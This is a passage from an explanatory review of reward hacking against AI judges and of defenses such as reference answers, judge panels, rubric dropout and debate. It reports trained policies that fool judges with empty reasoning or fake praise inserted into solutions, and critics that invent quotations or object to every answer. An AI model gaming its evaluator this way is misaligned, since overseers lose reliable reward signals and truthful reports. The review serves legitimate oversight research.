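Rentschler and Roberts then added three evaluators from other developers, with fixed weights, and averaged the four log probabilities. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. The policy had learned to produce kinds of empty reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

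This failure is more telling because the ensemble averaged the logarithms of its evaluators' probabilities, which lets one firm objection lower the reward sharply. If three evaluators give a bad answer a 90% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a single probability of 29%. The cautious rules that worked for Coste and colleagues, with reward models fitted to gold labels, have much the same effect. This method only protects against a bad answer if at least one evaluator objects to it.

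Showing the evaluator a small number of correct answers worked much better. For a random 10% of training problems, Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answer before it made its judgment, and accuracy then stayed stable through the longer training. With 1% of problems, accuracy declined only slightly.

So few answers may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the evaluator's "yes" probability. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a trick gets a probability of 0.99 and an honest solution gets 0.90. On an ordinary problem, the trick leads by log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.1. If the evaluator knows the true answer and gives the trick only 0.001, the honest solution leads by log(0.90/0.001), or about 6.8. One such problem outweighs about 70 ordinary ones, so answers for 1% of the problems can cancel most of the incentive to cheat. The effect depends on a reward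 that has no lower limit and that the training method doesn't rescale. A judge that only accepts or rejects would need more true answers.

Stopping training when accuracy on held-out problems peaked could also avoid the collapse, but Rentschler and Roberts point out that this does not fix the evaluator's weakness.

### A panel that must agree

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested a stricter ensemble, which accepts an answer only if judges from three model families all accept it. Most of its experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both policy and judge. The policy wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems, and the judge accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the solution. DPO then trained the policy to prefer accepted answers over rejected ones. After two rounds, Zhou tested the policy on 1,319 new problems.

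Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate (the share of answers it accepted) rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. DPO's built-in KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, did not prevent this. In a control experiment that replaced the judge with an answer key, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the pass rate did not inflate, so the judge's verdicts were responsible for the inflation.

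The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the false-positive rate and m the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) of all answers correctly and (1 − a)f wrongly. Adding these and subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − am.

Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was about 0.036, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51. After training, using the error rates from one of the runs, the gap was 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.72. It averaged 0.735 over the three runs. Nearly all of the growth came from the false-positive rate, f. The judge accepted more of the policy's mistakes, although the policy made them about as often as before.

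A pass rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. The policy was so inaccurate because Zhou told it to return only a short answer and turned off its step-by-step reasoning. The gap could therefore be as large as 0.79. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was 0.84 before training, so the gap could be at most 0.16. After training, the gap was 0.09. It was small because there were fewer wrong answers, not because the judge had become reliable, as it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

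Judges not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterward. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. A panel that required the original, Llama and Gemma judges to all agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. In the 55% run, the strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so requiring the other two to agree lowered the rate by only 2 percentage points.

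To explain this, Zhou assumes that judges without access to the truth all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of the wrong answers. If the judges' errors were unrelated, a panel of three that had to agree unanimously would accept only 12.5%. But all three tend to accept the plausible ones, so the panel accepts about 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the panel accepts 73%. A majority vote does worse, with acceptance rising from 50% to 97%. Zhou proves that under this assumption, making more errors plausible can only raise the chance that a voting rule accepts them, as long as an extra vote in favor can never turn acceptance into rejection.

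The measurements only partly support this account. If the three judges had erred independently at their final rates, the panel would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers instead of 55%, so their tendency to err on the same answers adds only 8 percentage points. Most of the panel's failure comes from training, which made wrong answers convincing to each judge separately. After training, all three judges newly accepted 255 wrong answers. For 117 of these, none of the judges had accepted the policy's earlier answer to the same problem.

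Training directly on the panel's verdict rewarded the policy for satisfying all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Yue and Vance's vote among five judges had a similar weakness, but its members shared a tendency to reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones.

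### Making the judge answer first

When Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched, reduced this to 1.2%. The judge could still see the policy's answer under this procedure, and its own answer was correct 97% of the time.

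This works because a judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The judge told to solve the problem had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so it either let the policy's answer influence its own or never really solved the problem.

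Some of the improvement may come from extra computation rather than the order of the steps, because the procedures may differ in how much the judge could reason. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens, and its instructions listed the score before the explanation. In a later set of runs, Zhou turned on reasoning for a judge that solved the problems itself and gave it 2,048 tokens.

Zhou also tested the idea as a training reward, using a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics barely changed.

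The result held with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy, but the evidence is limited. The policy hacked the reward in three of five runs with an ordinary judge and in none of three runs with the problem-solving judge. However, one of those three runs used a random seed that had not led to hacking with the ordinary judge either.

The judge in these experiments was unusually strong compared with the policy. It could solve 93% of the problems by itself, while the policy, with its reasoning turned off, solved about 20%. A judge this accurate produces a fairly good answer key, which makes the reward close to a verifiable one. Oversight is hardest in the opposite case, where the policy can do things that the judge can't.

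In Zhou's tests on programming problems, making the judge commit to its own solution first backfired with the weakest judge. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge picked the best. When the model judged its own programs, the gap between the judge's approval of its picks and their actual success on tests was 0.59. Committing to a solution first widened the gap to 0.64, since most of the model's solutions were wrong. The same procedure narrowed the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better. The method also needs answers that a judge can compare with its own, which rules out most open-ended writing.

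### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a defense for judges that grade against a rubric. At every training step, they remove a random part of each prompt's criteria and compute the reward from the rest. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, so the scores remain comparable. If a policy has learned a shortcut for satisfying one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy list, the shortcut earns no reward when that criterion is removed.

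With dropout, a trick that exploits a single criterion still raises the expected reward. Suppose two answers each lead their group by one point on a rubric of ten criteria, one because it alone satisfies a single criterion and the other because it is slightly better on all ten. If a coin toss decides whether to hide each criterion, both keep an expected lead of half a point. But the first answer's lead is either one point or zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second's has a standard deviation of only about 0.16. Noisy rewards slow learning, so dropout should slow the learning of narrow tricks more than that of broad improvements. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

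One study trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with and without dropout, which hides some of the scoring criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, provided the gold score every 20 steps. Without dropout, the largest policy's gold score on science questions peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell by 21.5 points by step 600. Hiding about half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points. On medical questions, the average gold score over the last 200 steps was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without. Smaller policies showed similar but uneven gains, and the smallest medical policy gained nothing from hiding half of the criteria. Each setting was run only once.

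Early stopping would have helped more than dropout. On science questions, the largest policy's peak gold score without dropout was about 10 points higher than its average late in training with dropout. Dropout had little effect on peak scores, so it is mainly useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

In the medical runs, hiding between 20% and 50% of the criteria helped, while hiding 60% did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Hiding similar criteria together raised the gold score further in both subjects and at every model size. If two criteria measure the same thing, hiding half of the rubric at random removes both only about a quarter of the time, whereas treating them as one block removes both half of the time. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers made the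 gold score lower than with no defense.

The gold judge used the same kind of rubric as the training judge, so these results don't measure flaws in the rubrics themselves, such as those that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Hiding criteria at random doesn't add criteria that a rubric lacks.

### The defenses compared

The defenses that largely controlled reward hacking had judges that could refer to a correct answer or usually work one out. The other defenses at best delayed or reduced the damage, except for early stopping, which needs an outside measure to determine when to stop.

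| Defense | Judge | Task | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, weights 0.001 to 0.1 | 14B, no reference answer | Open-ended instructions | Policy hacked the judge at every weight | Liu and colleagues |
| KL penalty, weight 0.05 | 1.5B, shown the correct answer | Grade-school mathematics | Prevented collapse of the 1.5B policy; little help to the 0.5B policy | Ackermann and colleagues |
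| Gradient regularization | 1.5B, shown the correct answer | Grade-school mathematics | Higher accuracy than the KL penalty with both policies | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Average of four evaluators | The policy itself and three other models | Grade-school mathematics | Accuracy still collapsed late in training | Rentschler and Roberts |
| Correct answers shown on 1% of problems | The policy itself | Grade-school mathematics | Only a slight late decline | Rentschler and Roberts |
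| Unanimous panel as the reward | Three model families, no reference answer | Grade-school mathematics | Panel accepted 73% of wrong answers, up from 41% | *More Convincing, Not More Correct* |
| Judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 4B, able to solve 93% of problems | Grade-school mathematics | No wrong answers accepted; policy's accuracy flat | *More Convincing, Not More Correct* |
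| Rubric dropout, about half of the criteria | GPT-4o-mini with a rubric | Science questions | Gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| Early stopping at the gold score's peak | GPT-4o-mini with a rubric | Science questions | Gold score of 67.5%, against a late average of 50.4% | Yang and colleagues |

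## Debate tested by selecting among sampled answers

A judge that can't work out the correct answer may still recognize a mistake when someone points to it. Debate relies on this, and developers would like to know whether debate works before they pay to train two opposing players. Training runs are hard to interpret, because a poor result may come from the rules of the debate, the training settings or one player learning faster than the other. Some researchers therefore use best-of-n selection, which takes less compute than training and can optimize one player at a time.

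### From persuasive arguments to better answers

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. At each turn, the researchers sampled several arguments and kept the one most likely to persuade a judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. In *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program had verified, so part of debate's benefit came from giving the judge evidence it lacked.

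*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covers nine tasks, and in six of them the judge could see all the information the debaters had. The judge's accuracy barely changed when one argument was sampled per turn instead of four. The researchers called this a "mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method.

Both experiments measured how often a judge picked the correct answer from two given ones. For training, it matters more whether the solutions that win debates are better.

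### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested debate by selecting among sampled answers. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. That took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, read each branch of the resulting tree and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The probability it gave to "yes" was the solver's score.

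The team then worked backward from the ends of the tree. In the version without rebuttals, it first shifted the critic's choices toward the critiques that lowered a solution's score most. The average score under those choices became the solution's value. Finally, it shifted the solver's choices toward the solutions with the highest values. If an answer ranks kth from the bottom among N, best-of-n selects it with probability

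(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the probability of selecting the top one rises from 2% at n = 1 to 18% at n = 10 and 33% at n = 20. The formula requires no new samples, so one tree is enough to compare different combinations of solver and critic strengths, such as a strong solver facing a weak critic.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the judge alone gives a flawed solution 0.90 and a correct one 0.80, so selection favors the flawed one. Each solution has three possible critiques. Depending on which one the judge sees, the flawed solution scores 0.90, 0.85 or 0.10, and the correct one scores 0.80, 0.70 or 0.60. Averaged over the critiques, the correct solution leads by 0.70 to 0.62. If the critic always uses its most damaging critique, the correct solution leads by 0.60 to 0.10.

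The 28 questions came from three sources: LiveCodeBench, competitive programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, puzzles that require inferring a rule from colored grids; and miniF2F, mathematical theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. The team chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5% but at most 60% of attempts, so that selecting among sampled answers could improve the results.

### Adding a critic helped, but selecting its critiques did not

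On the programming questions, selecting solutions using the judge alone produced overoptimization. The solver's win rate rose while the share of correct solutions fell. On the grid puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so selecting with a weak judge was not always harmful.

On the programming questions, adding a critic removed the decline, lowered the win rate, and raised accuracy. It also helped with the Lean proofs. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where the solver's win rate went up.

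Some of these gains might have come from the extra text that a debate generates. To check, the team let the solver's thinking run as long as the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on the programming questions and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs. The general pattern also held with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved.

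Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to the solver's accuracy, but this doesn't show that a stronger critic is useless. Accuracy depends only on which solution ranks first, and in the invented example an average critic already ranks the correct one first. The estimates also become noisier as selection concentrates on a few critiques, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

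Even the unselected critic had an advantage, because each solution's value was an average over 50 critiques. According to a follow-up analysis posted under the results, averaging had a large effect, while selecting the harshest critiques added little except on programming questions with rebuttals. A judge in a training run might read only one critique per solution and so get no benefit from averaging.

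The results also varied between questions, which the overall average does not show. Critic selection helped on five of the ten programming questions, mainly because the better critiques gave a specific input that made the program fail. It hurt on a question where even the best critiques gave no such input.

One faulty program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique tested the formula on small cases, wrongly concluded that it matched each time, and left the judge at 59% in the program's favor. A stronger critique tested a center with two neighbors, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the true answer was 4, which brought the judge's score down to zero. The true answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbor and four more on average to reach the other. Selection favors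 whatever convinces the judge, which in this case was a wrong calculation that led to the right verdict.

### When a critic improves the judge's verdicts

A developer can test whether a critic makes the judge's labels more accurate before studying how selection affects the solver. Elasky and Nakasako's first results, from February 2026, showed that it mostly did not. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When two GPT-5-mini models each defended their own program, a GPT-5-nano judge accepted wrong programs 90% of the time. The rate was 39% when the models argued without responding to each other and 30% when the judge saw only the programs. When both programs were wrong, the judge tended to treat one side of a lively argument as correct.

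Debate beat consultancy in one condition, with a single solver and a critic on ARC-AGI puzzles. Choosing the best of four speeches at each turn raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) then tested the one-solver arrangement in more capable models. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and in the baseline the solver explained its answer without a critic. The researchers scored the judge by *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it applies that label with the share of answers in that category that it identifies. A judge that accepts everything when 60.8% of answers are correct has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.38.

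The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
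| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance.

In the three pairings that improved, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and later rebuttals changed almost nothing.

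Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but debate improved only three of them, so that advantage isn't enough. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the results don't show whether either would be enough by itself.

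Checking may also protect the judge less than it seems to. In their June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) split the verdicts by whether the critic was right. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, even though this judge almost always appeared to check. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky et al. suspect that the judge is often "just rubber stamping" the critic's view. Such a judge gives better labels only while the critic is trying to be accurate.

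One commenter objected that a critic free to agree makes the setup a more elaborate grader rather than an adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that it was not adversarial. The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might overstate the benefit of debate. In the three pairings that improved, ordinary accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 points, though less than macro-F1 did.

The update also added mathematics problems and reported improvements in five of eight pairings, but that count depends on the baseline. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate beat consultancy only because consultancy had lowered the judge's score. A developer who already uses a single AI judge would have gained nothing here from adding this critic.

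People may use debates better than some AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about little-known technologies before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with a single consultant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. These AI judges already knew most of the answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would handle questions beyond their knowledge.

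### A widening gap between judge and policy

A judge that stays fixed while the policy improves faces an ever stronger opponent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight depends on the difference in ability. They had models of varying strength play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. In this system the overseer wins with probability

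1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)),

so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

In debates over one set of factual questions, models with higher general ability were better judges but no more successful as debaters. This is encouraging because it suggests that judging can improve faster than persuasion. Engels and colleagues then used the fitted ratings to calculate how often *nested* oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step must succeed. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. The rates generally fell as the gap grew.

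Debate's lead is smaller than it looks, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% is therefore barely better than guessing. The models were also prompted to deceive but not trained to, so the flat debater ratings may not hold for a policy trained against its judge.

### Exploits that selection rarely finds

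Best-of-n can raise the probability of any kind of answer by at most a factor of n. If the starting model uses a trick in one answer in 10,000, best-of-20 selects it at most 0.2% of the time, even if the judge always prefers it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each success makes the trick more common in the next round. Arcadia Alignment sampled 1,400 solutions for its 28 questions, and these would most likely contain no junk answers at the rate the policy of Lyu and colleagues produced them on its own. Best-of-20 is also only about 2 nats of KL divergence, and some of the accuracy curves with a critic were starting to bend downward by that point.

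Selection also carries nothing over from one question to the next. Suppose a confident closing sentence persuades the judge on any topic, and the starting model writes it 1% of the time. Best-of-20 can select it on at most 18% of questions, but a policy in training can learn it on a few questions and then use it on all of them. Arcadia Alignment calls such habits "universal judge-hacking" and notes that its method can't detect them.

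The team describes success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. It is doubtful that it is even necessary for the critic, because training could teach a critic to compute counterexamples reliably, while selection can't produce one if none of the 50 sampled critiques contains it. Training the critic might therefore help even though selecting among its critiques adds little. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, debate's main benefit emerged only as training went on.

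## Training runs in which debate supplies the reward

Training is the only way to find out what happens when a solver learns from the judge's verdicts while a critic learns to sway them. Kenton and colleagues tested this in a study published in August 2026 by training the same policy against the same judge with and without a critic, and continuing long after accuracy had peaked.

### One judge, with and without a critic

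The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The team used the known answers only to measure accuracy and held out half of the problems to test the policy.

In the baseline, the judge read only the solution, and its eight votes set the solver's reward. In debate, the votes divided the reward between the solver and the critic. Another run based the reward on the answer key, to show how much the policy could learn when the reward was correct.

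Debate training taught the policy both to write solutions and to critique them. For each problem, the program chose a turn at random and had the policy write any earlier turn once. It then sampled several versions of the chosen turn, continued the debate from each to a verdict, and trained the policy on the differences between their rewards. Each critique was therefore compared with other critiques of the same solution, while each solution's reward depended on a single critique.

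Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones is right 87% of the time and has a coefficient of 0.69. If it later accepts 66 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones, it is still right 72% of the time, but its coefficient falls to 0.22. They treat a falling coefficient as the sign of reward hacking, whether the judge accepts too much or rejects too much.

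Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's coefficient fell steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less and the coefficient held up for much longer. Accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

The baseline policy had learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. One problem involves a secretary who types nine letters, always taking the top one from a pile that grows during the day. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The policy answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are left. It ignored letter 9, which may already have been typed or may arrive at any point in the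 afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The solution included fake comments in which a critic found no flaws and a judge praised the logic, and the real judge accepted it. During training, the judge's written analyses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Fake praise works on any problem, which may be why hacking spread so easily to new ones. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy rewarded by the answer key earned much more reward on those problems than on new ones, while the gap was much smaller for the policy rewarded by the judge. They conclude that fooling a judge generalizes more easily than solving math problems. Yue and Vance found that hacking barely spread when a judge's mistakes concerned individual facts, so the kind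 of error probably matters.

### How much the critic added

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The study's headline figure is the share of the gap between the judge and the answer key that debate closed:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is much less certain than the improvement, because the top of the gap comes from a single run. The 95% interval for that run extends down to 75.9%, and at that value debate would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. If the interval extends equally far upward, debate could have closed as little as a third. The true uncertainty is larger, because the team counted several solutions to the same problem as independent.

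The comparison also scores each run at its peak, which the team found using the answer key. The baseline's 72.6% is therefore what a developer would get from the judge alone with perfect early stopping. The critic adds about two percentage points for that developer, and more for one who has no answer key and might train far past the peak.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and ended about eight points above it. Unlike the judge in Zhou's mathematics experiments, this judge was therefore weaker than the policy for most of training, though not by much.

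To find out whether the players were still learning, the team matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training against each other. Solvers stopped clearly improving after about 40% of training, and critics after about 25%. The players didn't cycle through the same strategies, as Irving and colleagues had feared, and may have reached the stable equilibrium that debate's designers hope for. But because neither player was changing much while accuracy stayed level, the second half of the run is a weaker test than its length suggests.

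### What the critic learned to write

Some of the critiques were as good as the method requires. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest value of a product and assumed that a certain sum could be as low as about 3.62. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that the relevant equation has only one real root at that value, while the problem requires three. The objection was correct, and the judge rejected the solution.

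More often, the critic pointed to skipped steps or quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Quibbles seldom won a majority of the eight votes, but they sometimes won a few, which was enough to make them worthwhile. If conceding earns nothing and a weak objection earns one vote in eight, the critic does better by objecting every time. Over the course of training, the critic went from often conceding that a solution was correct to rarely doing so.

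A critic prompted to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions ended up behaving the same way as one prompted to present the strongest case against every solution.

In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, because after training developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They are less happy with the style of the critiques, which relied on bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a catastrophic flaw.

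### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The policy hacked this judge sooner. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's coefficient, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. Accuracy was lowest without a critic, higher with one, and highest with the rebuttal, when the solver did nearly as well as in the main debate runs with the stronger judge. The rebuttal had not helped with the stronger judge, whose verdicts had stayed reliable without it.

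The weakened judge started from a lower coefficient, but with a rebuttal it got worse at about the same rate as the stronger judge did without one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for accuracy than the starting level, which fits the earlier finding that a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it stays accurate during training.

The debates became more dishonest and hostile. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver responded with capital letters and accusations. The extra turn improved the verdicts even though both sides were arguing badly. This is encouraging for the method, but it is unclear why it worked.

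### Players told to mislead

In another test, the solver was prompted to hide a subtle error in its solution and give a wrong final answer. Accuracy began much lower, and one early solution even mentioned that its answer was supposed to be wrong. Training then raised accuracy to about the same peak as without the prompt, both in the baseline and in debate. Debate again had the higher peak accuracy and the more reliable judge.

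Against the weakened judge, the misled solver learned to ignore its instructions after about 20% of the training steps, and only then began to hack the judge. The team also ran a debate with this judge in which they instructed the critic to bring about the wrong verdict. The solver reached roughly the same peak accuracy, but the judge did worse because the critic kept inventing errors throughout training.

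The solver probably stopped following its instructions because solving the problem was the easier way to win. That makes the test a mild one, as the researchers say. A prompt is much easier to override than a goal that earlier training has built into the model.

### Alternatives that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of making the single judge harder to fool without adding a critic. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and the policy was rewarded for the one it preferred, in the hope that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The policy hacked this judge faster than one that saw a single solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In the second, the policy wrote its solutions as short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the baseline, perhaps because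 the format took effort away from the mathematics.

Two variants of debate failed as well. Allowing draws, or using critics whose weights never changed, gave results similar to the baseline or worse.

### Limits on the critic and on the pace of training

Kenton and colleagues report that debate itself needed a safeguard, a limit on the critic's visible text. In early trials without that limit, the critic hacked the judge and the solver's accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins almost every time, correct and incorrect solutions earn nearly the same reward, so the solver has little to learn from.

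In the main runs, the critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the penalty for exceeding it grew with the number of extra words. Its hidden reasoning had no length limit. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic grew more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers now regard judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training, at least with current models, unless something restrains the players.

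The word limit is partly a defense against overoptimization. It restricts the available policies, which is one of the remedies Skalse and colleagues proposed, and it resembles a limit on KL divergence. If each word of a learned critique adds half a nat on average, 100 words add 50 nats and 1,000 words add 500.

The word limit restricts the critic, which developers discard, whereas a KL penalty restricts the solver and holds back even its real improvements. Under the word limit, the solver can change as much as the reward pushes it to. The limit may still harm the solver indirectly, because a critic may be unable to explain a subtle error in 100 words. It also adds no penalty for using bold type or bluffing within those 100 words.

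A developer can also notice a dominant critic without an answer key, because the critic's rising share of the votes shows up in the reward. In the baseline, solver hacking looks like success in the reward. Setting a word limit is therefore easier than choosing when to stop training, though a developer still needs true answers to check that accuracy is as high as it could be.

The other restraint was a lower learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. The team used a quarter of the baseline's rate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The effect of the lower rate is harder to separate from the main result. If the distance a policy moves is proportional to the learning rate, the debate solver had moved only a quarter as far as the baseline by any given step. The baseline's fake commentary reached 90% of solutions after 30% of training.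 At a quarter of the speed, it would have taken 120% of training to reach that level, so a run of the same length would have ended first.

The paper reports no single-judge run at the lower rate, so some of debate's stability may come from slower training. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because debate reached a higher peak and its solver had leveled off by the end of training. With the weakened judge, debates with a rebuttal also did better than debates without one.

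The paper and its appendices don't mention a KL penalty, an ensemble of judges or any similar regularizer. The training algorithm could include one, because it is proprietary and the paper doesn't describe it. If it does, the baseline presumably had the same protection and still failed.

Averaging eight votes from one judge isn't an ensemble of different judges either. If a judge accepts a bad solution 90% of the time, averaging eight of its votes only estimates that rate more precisely. The baseline also used eight votes.

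### When the judge learns to say no

A second team trained debaters in 2026, and the solver improved while the judge got much worse. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played both debaters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The team compared debates of two lengths with a solver judged alone and a solver rewarded by the answer key.

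With the Llama judge, the solver's accuracy rose in every run. Solvers trained with debate finished with accuracy between that of the solver judged without a critic and that of the solver rewarded by the answer key. But in the longer debates, the judge became far less accurate after the first 50 steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. In the longer debates, it first agreed with the solution, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

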